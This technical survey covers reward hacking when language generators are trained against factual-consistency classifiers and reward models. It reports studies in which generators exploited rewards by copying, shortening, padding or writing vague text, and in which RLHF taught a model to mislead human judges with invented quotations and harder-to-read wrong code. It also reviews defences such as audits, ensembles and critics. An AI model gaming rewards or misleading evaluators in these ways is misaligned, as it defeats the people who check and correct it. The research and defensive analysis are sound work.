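The damage depends on how the false acceptances rank against the correct outputs. If they scored 0.85 instead of 0.99, the classifier's accuracy would still be 91.5%, because accuracy only depends on which side of the threshold each score falls on, but their share at the 9th power would be 13% instead of 37%. It is quite possible for false acceptances to rank highest, since a summary that repeats the source's words but swaps two dates may well score higher than a correct paraphrase.

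### Where high-scoring mistakes come from

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2022) describes three ways a bad output can earn a high reward. Some training labels may be wrong, an irrelevant feature may correlate with good labels, or the training data may contain nothing like the output. The paper demonstrates all three on synthetic Sudoku tasks, and the last two also on real translation or summarisation tasks.

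| Cause | Task | Accuracy of the reward model | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Sudoku (synthetic) | 99.3% | over 80% of grids invalid |
| Irrelevant feature | Sudoku (synthetic) | 99.9% | 92.8% of grids with the rewarded feature invalid |
| Irrelevant feature | Chinese–English translation | not reported | over three quarters of translations contain an ellipsis |
| Gap in the data | Sudoku (synthetic) | 96.5% | over 90% of grids invalid |
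| Gap in the data | summaries of groups of articles | 79% | over 90% of summaries have at most two tokens |
| Gap in the data | German–English translation | not reported | long translations become repetitive |

In the Sudoku tasks, the generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a finished grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. Sudoku let the researchers control the flaws in the training data and check every output with certainty.

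For the first experiment, the researchers built a dataset of a million grids and labelled 500 invalid ones (0.05% of the data) as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier made few errors on the test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it. During reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids came to end in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that over 80% of the grids were valid, but the true share never reached 15%. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The wrong labels did so much harm because they were systematic. If the same 500 errors had been spread over grids with nothing in common, the classifier would have had no simple rule to learn from them.

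In the second Sudoku experiment, all the labels were correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number among their last nine. The classifier learned to detect these repeats, and the generator learned to avoid them. The generator's invalid grids without such repeats earned an average reward of 0.983, close to the 0.999 for valid grids.

The same thing happened by accident in the translation experiment. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and the researchers trained a model to predict whether each word was free of error. Ellipses are hard to get wrong, and the experts had marked 98.3% of them as correct, so the generator began inserting them. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, fell from 23.1 before reinforcement learning to at most 21.0 afterwards. In another run the rewarded word was "conduct", and the generator translated a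 sentence about countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus as saying that they had "been able to conduct the evidence". Banning a particular word would probably not have helped for long, because the generator could have found another.

The experiment with summaries is the closest to this report's subject. Each summary had to be faithful to every article in a group, and a classifier trained on human judgments of faithfulness supplied the reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the data didn't determine how it should score shorter ones. The generator ended up writing almost nothing. As Pang and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier may not have been wrong, because a two-token summary can be technically supported by the articles. The problem was at least partly that faithfulness was the whole reward.

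The experiments used small models and don't show how often such failures occur, a question Pang and colleagues leave to later work. But all three causes are present in ordinary consistency data. TrueTeacher's labels were more often wrong for summaries marked consistent, hypotheses built from the premise's words are mostly entailed, and most datasets contain few very short or repetitive texts.

Reward models can also be equally accurate and still rank outputs differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, changing only the random seeds. Models of the same size for the same task had nearly the same accuracy, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant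 replies. In the summarisation task, reinforcement learning then made the reward models agree even less about how to rank the generator's outputs. A generator trained on one reward model was partly learning that model's peculiarities.

The third task was factual consistency on XSum, with classifiers trained on ANLI. The largest averaged 91.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only half a point. Here the main problem was that every classifier in the detailed comparison led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that generators learn to write very little whatever the classifier, because it is such a simple way to satisfy a factuality reward.

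### Loopholes in consistency rewards

Copying is a second easy way to raise the score. In the run by Pham and colleagues in which answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of answer words in long verbatim matches with the source passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. A measure of whether the answers contained the known correct facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

The reward in that run was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model found supported. If ρ is the share of sentences that the generator copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that are supported, the reward is

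R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Human annotators of RAGTruth found that 12.2% of sentences written in a generator's own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, an answer written entirely in the generator's own words would average 87.8% supported sentences, and one copied entirely from the passages would average 98.1%. Even with a checker that makes no mistakes, the generator could gain about ten points by copying, without getting better at writing supported sentences. Copying may be acceptable in some uses, such as finding quotations in legal documents, but it defeats the purpose of a summary or an explanation.

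Standard GRPO strengthens the habit of copying because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues examined the sentences whose probability an update would change. The update would have made 75.5% of the supported, self-written sentences more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones. DPO also led to copying, but less of it, with a copied share of 53.4%.

When the researchers subtracted a penalty for copying from the reward, the copied share dropped to 11.8%, but the generator still scored well in other ways. It declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. A vacuous sentence is one the checker accepts on the basis of the question alone, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. A generator that can't use one loophole is therefore likely to use another.

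A classifier's prior knowledge creates another loophole. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three large language models on pairs whose premises had been altered so that they no longer supported the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the hypothesis was one they labelled true when asked about it separately. They seem to have judged whether the hypothesis was true instead of whether it followed from the premise. The three models date from 2022 and 2023, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

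*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this bias does little harm when the premise is true, since the truth of the hypothesis then tends to match the correct label. This may hold for an average dataset, but it doesn't help with faithfulness, because an article and an added detail can both be accurate without the article supporting the detail, as with the job title that Roit and colleagues' generator gave to Kevin O'Malley. The problem is worse when what the classifier learned is wrong or out of date, because the generator may have learned the same error, especially if both models were trained on similar text.

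McKenna and colleagues also found that the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis when its verb phrase was more common than the premise's. Favoring the more common phrase often gives the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than the specific words that entail them, as with "run" and "sprint". But using such a model as a reward could push a generator toward common, general wording even where it doesn't follow from the source.

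Sometimes a judge's instructions create the loophole. *WinSyn* (2026), an automated system for testing companies' question-answering software, includes a prompt for judging faithfulness. The judge splits an answer into claims and is told to mark common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported. The score is the average across claims, with partly supported claims counting half. This is reasonable for testing a system that nobody has trained on the score, but using the score as a reward would encourage a generator to pad its answers with obvious truths.

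The table brings these loopholes together with those from earlier experiments.

| Loophole | Cause | Visible sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening | Fewer claims give the classifier less to reject. | Length falls as the score rises. | Pang and colleagues' two-token summaries; a milder drop in length in Roit and colleagues' experiments |
| Copying | Copied sentences are nearly always supported. | Outputs share long runs of words with the source. | The copied share nearly doubled in Pham and colleagues' run. |
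| Vagueness | General statements are easier to support than specific ones. | Names, numbers and dates disappear. | Numbers became rarer with all the classifiers that Eisenstein and colleagues compared in detail. |
| True but irrelevant statements | The reward counts support but not relevance. | Outputs wander away from the prompt. | *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found them in about two fifths of long responses. |
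| Redundant true statements | Each repetition earns a reward of its own. | Several sentences have nearly the same meaning. | FaithRL's generator kept restating who had directed two films. |
| Details the classifier knows | The classifier accepts what it remembers as true. | Outputs contain plausible facts that are missing from the source. | McKenna and colleagues' tests with altered premises; the ambassador in Roit and colleagues' summaries |

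Only the last loophole always requires the classifier to accept an unsupported statement. Copied, irrelevant and redundant statements can all be fully supported, so even a perfect consistency classifier would accept them. Better training data for the classifier would therefore close only some of the loopholes. A reward for the share of supported claims also encourages the generator to shorten its output when it has few safe claims to make, and to add irrelevant ones when it has many.

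Learned reward models also score some meaningless texts as highly as normal ones. In Pang and colleagues' German–English experiment, the reward was BLEURT, a translation metric trained on expert ratings. Of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data, only 58 were highly repetitive, with more than 40% of their three-word sequences repeated. BLEURT gave an average score of 42.7 to long translations that were this repetitive and 42.3 to long translations with little repetition. A translation that ends by repeating "and then, you know" many times could therefore score as well as a normal one. A person who reads the outputs can easily spot such failures.

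### Over-optimisation curves

In the worked example, true quality rises and then falls as training pushes up the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have needed a huge number of judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a generator against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. The prompts were general instructions, and the rewards measured overall preference rather than consistency.

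They expressed how far the generator had moved as *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, relative to its starting value, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-*n* sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how strongly the improvement later reverses. These letters are unrelated to the penalty weights used earlier. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 outputs. Choosing the best of 22,000 would raise *d* to 3 and reduce the gain to 0.75, although the small model's own score would still be rising. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

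Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues think the two constants reflect different kinds of error. Selecting outputs with high scores favors those the reward model happened to overrate, so the true score rises less than the measured one. If the errors were independent of quality and either normally distributed or small, this would slow the rise in the true score but never reverse it. The reversal must have another cause, most likely outputs so unlike the reward model's training data that high scores are no longer a reliable sign of quality. This is the same problem as the gaps in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

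Larger reward models had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator was no better at exploiting the reward. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at nearly the same distance, with almost the same gap between measured and true scores, although the larger one started out better and had less to gain.

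*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning version of the formula also fits methods like DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Generators can therefore be over-optimised even without a separate reward model. Correcting the objective for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

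*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why the early gains grow roughly in proportion to *d*. If the true quality of outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of *n* random outputs is about σ√(2 log n) above the average when *n* is large. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence of roughly log n − 1, so the gain grows roughly in proportion to *d*, the square root of that divergence.

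They also prove a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. For any method, the true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data and *p* is the chance that an output in the data is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second limit is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs. The data reveal nothing about any other output, so the gain can't exceed what comes from picking the best of about 2*pM*. Increasing *pM* from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises this limit by only 38%. Once *K* passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit on true quality. The theorem explains why gains stop but not why they reverse, which depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

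In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain fitted the square root of log M very well, where M is the number of comparisons. This explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, but log M explained 99.0%, so the results show sharply diminishing returns from extra data without settling the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed generator and didn't train one.

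None of these studies measured a curve of faithfulness against optimization strength for a consistency reward. The best hint comes from Roit and colleagues' experiment on XSum, in which human ratings were higher with the weaker KL penalty than with the stronger one. This suggests that training had not yet passed the point where faithfulness peaks, although it had already shortened the summaries.

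### Does training teach generators to mislead people?

Over-optimisation is harder to catch because bad outputs don't always look bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong answers more convincing. One of their tasks closely resembles checking a text against a source, though they were not studying consistency rewards. In that task, a generator based on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights received a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the other task, a second generator wrote short programs.

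For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes each and access to the story, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each. The last two columns cover only problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

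| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three settings. After training, the generator supported its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that people found more believable, and its arguments had fewer internal contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues stressed that they had not designed the training to produce this behaviour. When they used true correctness as the reward, the generator misled people much less.

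Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in the code, which they describe in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut the text to fewer than 500 before giving it to the generator. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story, so they couldn't tell whether a quotation was real.

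In this situation the generator couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward couldn't have separated right answers from wrong ones anyway, so training could reward only persuasive arguments. When Chandna and his colleagues repeated the original training, the generator gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

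They then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the generator reason in writing before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 72%. In another run, they kept the newer model but again shortened and withheld the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but this time it did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the generator failed to learn the task but only partly explains the reward hacking, which must also have depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

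The re-examination reran only one of the three settings, question answering with a general preference reward, and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often can't read a whole source either. However, their paper did not mention that the stories were cut or withheld, and it presented the training as standard practice.

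The human results still show that one generator became better at misleading people who had the story in front of them. However, the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary, well-built training has this effect. Chandna and his colleagues think the risk is real, but expect that the reported effects are much larger than a realistic setup would produce.

### When the classifier can't see the whole source

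A consistency classifier can easily end up in the same position as those reward models. Suppose its input is cut off after the first sentence of the Harwick news item. "Cyclists may still cross the bridge" and "Cyclists must walk across the bridge" are then both neutral, although the full item supports the first and not the second. Any difference between their scores will come from wording or the classifier's background knowledge, and GRPO can magnify even a tiny difference.

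Truncating the source given to the classifier also lowers the scores of correct statements drawn from the missing part. A generator trained on these scores would learn to write only about the beginning of each source, and its measured faithfulness would improve as its summaries became less complete. If the generator's input is truncated too, the generator can only guess at the missing part or omit it.

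Classifiers that split a source into chunks avoid this problem, but rewards based on retrieved evidence can still have it, because retrieval may miss the passage that matters. A long context window doesn't guarantee a solution either, since the judges that Tang and colleagues tested did badly on texts that fitted easily into their context windows. Simple truncation, however, is easy to detect before training. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, comparing the average story length with the limit set in the code would have revealed it.

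## Preventing reward hacking

### Staying close to the reference model

The easiest defence is the KL penalty, which most training programs already include. It lowers the reward for outputs that the reference model would rarely write, so it works best against strange text such as endless repetition. Suppose a pattern makes up a share *s* of the reference model's outputs, and the generator comes to write only outputs with that pattern, in the same relative proportions as before. The KL divergence is then −log *s*. For a pattern found in one output in a million, the divergence is 13.8 and, with a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.69. For a pattern found in 30% of outputs, the divergence is 1.2 and the penalty is only 0.06, which is too small to stop the generator from switching to that pattern if the classifier overrates it by just 0.1.

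Many ways of exploiting a consistency reward are patterns that the generator already produces often before reinforcement learning. Pham and colleagues' generator already copied heavily, and Roit and colleagues' generator already added unsupported details. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, points out that if the reference model produces two outputs equally often, the measured reward alone determines which one training favors.

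Raising β doesn't solve this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty keeps the generator close to the reference model, including its faults, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward. The penalty therefore works well only if the reference model is already fairly good at the task.

A variation is to periodically replace the reference model with the current generator. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each stage multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), so *k* stages multiply it by exp(kr/β), exactly as one stage with a penalty of β/k would. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), after 1,200 steps, the score from the reward model was about the same with and without resets, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper suggests that the path of training matters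 as well as its endpoint. Nobody seems to have tested resets with a consistency reward.

Early stopping ends training before false acceptances dominate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that how much it can help depends on the starting point. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. In the paper's simulation, a model chooses among a fixed set of responses, and a checker accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The table gives the results for three starting points.

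| Wrong responses among accepted ones at the start | Average reward | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | rises | rises throughout |
| 30% | rises | rises, then falls |
| 50% | rises | falls from the beginning |

In the last case, the best time to stop was before training began.

A case with only three possible responses helps explain this. One is correct, one is wrong but accepted, and one is rejected. Call the first two probabilities *G* and *H*. Each gradient step raises the raw score of an accepted response in proportion to its own probability, so log(H/G) changes at the rate

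(1 − G − H) × (H − G)

Although both accepted responses earn the same reward, the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other. In a real model the responses also share weights, so wrong ones can increase even when they start out rarer, as they eventually did in the 30% case.

To stop training at the right time, the trainer needs a measure of quality other than the reward, because the reward rises in all three cases. The KL divergence can't serve as that measure, because in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) it rose both in a run that made biographies much more accurate and in one that improved them only slightly. In practice, people have to label a sample of outputs from several saved versions of the generator. A hundred labels per version can reveal a collapse in quality but not a drop of a few points.

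### Adding rewards for relevance and detail

If a generator satisfies the consistency reward with useless text, the obvious next step is to reward usefulness too. The most informative test of this is in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions at length. VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward was

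F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

where *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the evidence supported. The first term is precision, with the 1 added to avoid dividing by zero, and the second rewards detail. *W* is 1 if a judge preferred the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The judge was the untrained model itself, which first wrote its own answer and then compared the two. A badly formatted response got −1.

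The researchers then varied the two weights. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rated the trained model's answer above the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
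| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, the answers contained more supported claims than before, so the generator was not simply making fewer claims. The lower win rate came from claims that had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term made this worse, and it also raised precision, because general statements are easy to add and to get right. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The answer described him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration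 law, so it scored high on both precision and detail.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% while lowering precision by only 1.6 points. It stopped working when the detail term became comparable in size. When the detail weight λ is 0.1, going from 10 supported claims to 30 adds 0.10 to the reward, as much as winning the comparison does. When λ is 0.01, the same increase in claims adds only 0.01. The paper describes a three-part reward, but the detail weight is zero for its main model.

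Part of the gain in precision came before reinforcement learning, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question. This raised precision to 55.9%. DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The researchers had matched the lengths of the two answers in each pair, so controlling length was not enough to keep the answers relevant.

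The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each response. Running its steps in parallel reduced this to under five seconds, but the checking models still occupied 32 graphics processors, compared with 40 for the rest of the training. The evaluation also used VeriScore, though with different underlying models, and no people checked the answers, so some of the gain in precision may reflect VeriScore's biases. This concern applies less to the win rates because GPT-4o supplied no rewards.

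A relevance judge like this one only checks whether an answer is better than the untrained model's, so an answer that is already better gets no further reward for leaving out the last few irrelevant claims.

### Rewarding coverage

Rewarding the number of supported claims encourages padding because any true claim counts. Scoring the answer against a checklist of facts it should contain avoids this. For the Harwick news item, the checklist might include the closure, its date, the cracks that caused it, the exemption for cyclists and the length of the repairs. Summary A covers the first three. Summary B, "Harwick council held a vote", covers none, although the entailment reward scored it slightly higher than A.

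In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such checklists for questions without a source document. They had the untrained model answer each question eight times, extracted the claims, and checked them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, became the checklist. They also trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

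The factual part of the reward combines three numbers. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share of items stated correctly among those the answer either states correctly or contradicts. Truthfulness is the small model's average score over all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and a length penalty discourages padding.

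These results are for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights that had not been trained as an assistant. Recall and precision come from the LongWiki test, and the win rate against the untrained model comes from LongFact.

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
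| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

As usual, rewarding only truthfulness reduced errors but made the answers much less informative. Rewarding only checklist coverage kept the answers informative but didn't improve precision, because the checklist couldn't penalise errors about facts that weren't on it. Using both rewards raised precision by almost 12 points without lowering recall. The high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the opponent was a pretrained model without fine-tuning, prompted with ten examples, which is easy to beat.

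Preparing the checklists and the small model took 20 hours, but other runs can reuse them. Scoring a response then took about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore, another method that looks up every claim.

The main limitation is that the checklist contains only facts that appeared in at least one of the untrained model's eight answers. Training can make the generator include these facts more reliably, but it gets no reward for adding new ones. For summaries, people or a stronger model could write the checklist from the source instead. They would have to decide what matters in each document, and the generator would learn to leave out everything else.

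### Making one reward conditional on another

Adding rewards lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this in HARPO, where their detector, HA-GRM, supplied the rewards for training a generator. If the detector marks no unsupported text, the response gets 1 plus a reward for good writing. If it marks any, the response gets no writing reward, and its score is the negative of the fraction of its characters that were marked.

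Suppose one summary is beautifully written (writing score 1) but the detector marks 5% of it, while another is faithful but dull (writing score 0). Averaging the two rewards gives the summaries nearly equal scores, 0.475 and 0.5, whereas the conditional reward gives them −0.05 and 1. Similarly, under the yes-or-no reward for whole answers, no amount of good material makes up for a contradiction.

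Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 3,700 summary and question-answering prompts and 3,000 creative-writing prompts. During training, the share of creative prompts fell gradually from 95% to 5%. They compared four rewards. The first two columns give the share of summaries and answers in which HA-GRM found unsupported text, so lower is better. The last two give scores from Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares responses.

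| Reward | Unsupported, summaries | Unsupported, answers | Creative writing | Difficult general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Consistency only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Conditional | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on each reward alone improved the measure it targeted but worsened another. Responses quickly became shorter with only the consistency reward and kept getting longer with only the writing reward. The conditional reward was much better than the average for summaries and general prompts, and slightly worse for answers and creative writing.

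The condition itself may not explain the better results. When the researchers kept it but mixed the two kinds of prompt in fixed proportions throughout, unsupported text appeared in 4.09% of summaries and 1.17% of answers, and the creative score was 23.65, all worse than with the averaged reward. The order of the prompts may therefore matter as much as the form of the reward. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

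HA-GRM, which also judged the first two columns, missed 28% of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth. A conditional reward increases the generator's gain from such misses, because an unsupported response that gets past the detector also earns the writing reward. A good response that is wrongly flagged loses both rewards. Conditional rewards are therefore a better choice when the detector is accurate.

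### Updating the classifier during training

The remedies so far leave the classifier unchanged, but the trainer can also correct its errors as the generator finds them. To do this, the trainer pauses the run, has people label outputs from the current generator, and retrains the classifier with these outputs added to its training data. The highest-scoring outputs are the most useful to label, since training will favour them next. In the earlier worked example, labelling 100 accepted outputs would reveal about 20 false acceptances before training and 37 at the ninth power.

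Labelling the generator's outputs suits the data gaps that Pang and colleagues described. A few hundred labelled examples would probably have been enough to teach their reward models about very short or repetitive text. But labelling takes people's time. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cites an estimate of $4 to check one long factual response, so five rounds of 500 responses would cost $10,000. Checking a summary against a short article is cheaper. The new labels only cover the kinds of text the generator has already produced, and they don't help with errors that the labellers miss too.

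#### Several classifiers

Without collecting new labels, the trainer can score each output with an ensemble of classifiers and use the lowest score as the reward. An unsupported output then gets a high reward only if every classifier accepts it. If three classifiers each accept 10% of unsupported outputs and their errors are independent, only 0.1% pass all three. But classifiers trained on similar data share many errors. If 4 of those 10 percentage points come from a flaw common to all three, at least 4% of unsupported outputs still pass, and the generator will learn to produce them.

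Taking the lowest score also causes more false alarms. If three classifiers each reject 5% of supported outputs and their errors are independent, together they reject about 14%, most likely the paraphrases and inferences that are hardest to judge. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. No way of combining classifiers can correct a preference that all of them share, such as the one for short summaries with few numbers, so the classifiers should differ in more than their random seeds. For instance, they could be trained on different data, or some could read whole texts and others single sentences.

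#### A critic that trains against the generator

Wu and colleagues automated the search for new errors. Their generator writes a short biography. A second language model, the critic, picks out one fact as probably wrong, and an outside validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fact is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the generator gets the opposite. Both models are trained on the results, in this case with repeated rounds of DPO.

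The method depends on the principle that a biography is free of errors exactly when its most doubtful fact is correct. A perfect critic would always name a wrong fact if there were one, so checking only the fact it named would be as good as checking every fact. A real critic only approximates this, but it improves with training.

The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 checks. In the first rounds, it fell slightly, to 64.1%, because the critic was not yet good at finding errors. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949 checks, and a fixed reward model that scored whole biographies reached only 72.3%.

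Wu and colleagues also tested what happens without a trained critic or a reliable validator, using the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training with the frozen critic gave the highest share of correct facts, partly because the generator stated fewer facts. With the trained critic, the number of correct facts rose. The frozen critic had also stopped being useful by late in training. About 81% of the facts it flagged as wrong were correct, roughly what random picking would give when 18% of facts are wrong, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. In a similar experiment with computer programs, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3%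 to 33.9% for a frozen critic but stayed above 39% for a trained one.

The experiment on biographies was small, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing, all of whom had Wikipedia articles. The method's weak point is the validator. The critic earns a reward whenever the validator rejects a fact, even by mistake, so it will learn to find facts that the validator wrongly rejects. The generator benefits when the validator wrongly accepts a fact. If the validator is the same small consistency classifier that the trainer was worried about, adding a critic won't make it more accurate. The method also checks only facts, not relevance.

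### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

Moya and colleagues prove that complete records of a training run, including every prompt, output, score and update, are not enough in general to tell whether the classifier has accepted wrong outputs. Suppose two worlds have the same generator, classifier and random choices, but all accepted outputs are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the classifier's scores, so both runs produce identical records, and any test computed from those records gives the same result in both worlds. For the same reason, no method that relies only on the records can be guaranteed to reduce wrong outputs without sometimes reducing correct ones instead. This applies to the KL penalty and to gradient regularisation, which favours solutions where small changes in the weights change the reward little. In their simulations, accepted errors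 grew under gradient regularisation, as they did under ordinary training.

The proof assumes that nobody knows anything about the task beyond the classifier's verdicts. A person who reads a two-word summary can tell that something is wrong, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the records. An audit is a systematic way to add that knowledge.

To test audits, Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B a puzzle with a deliberately poor checker. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the checker looked only at the last two of the resulting twelve digits. This is like a consistency classifier that reads only the last few words of a summary. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward.

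The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with wrong endings, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, without a KL penalty. In the audited runs, they revealed the true label of each accepted response with a fixed probability. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
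| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
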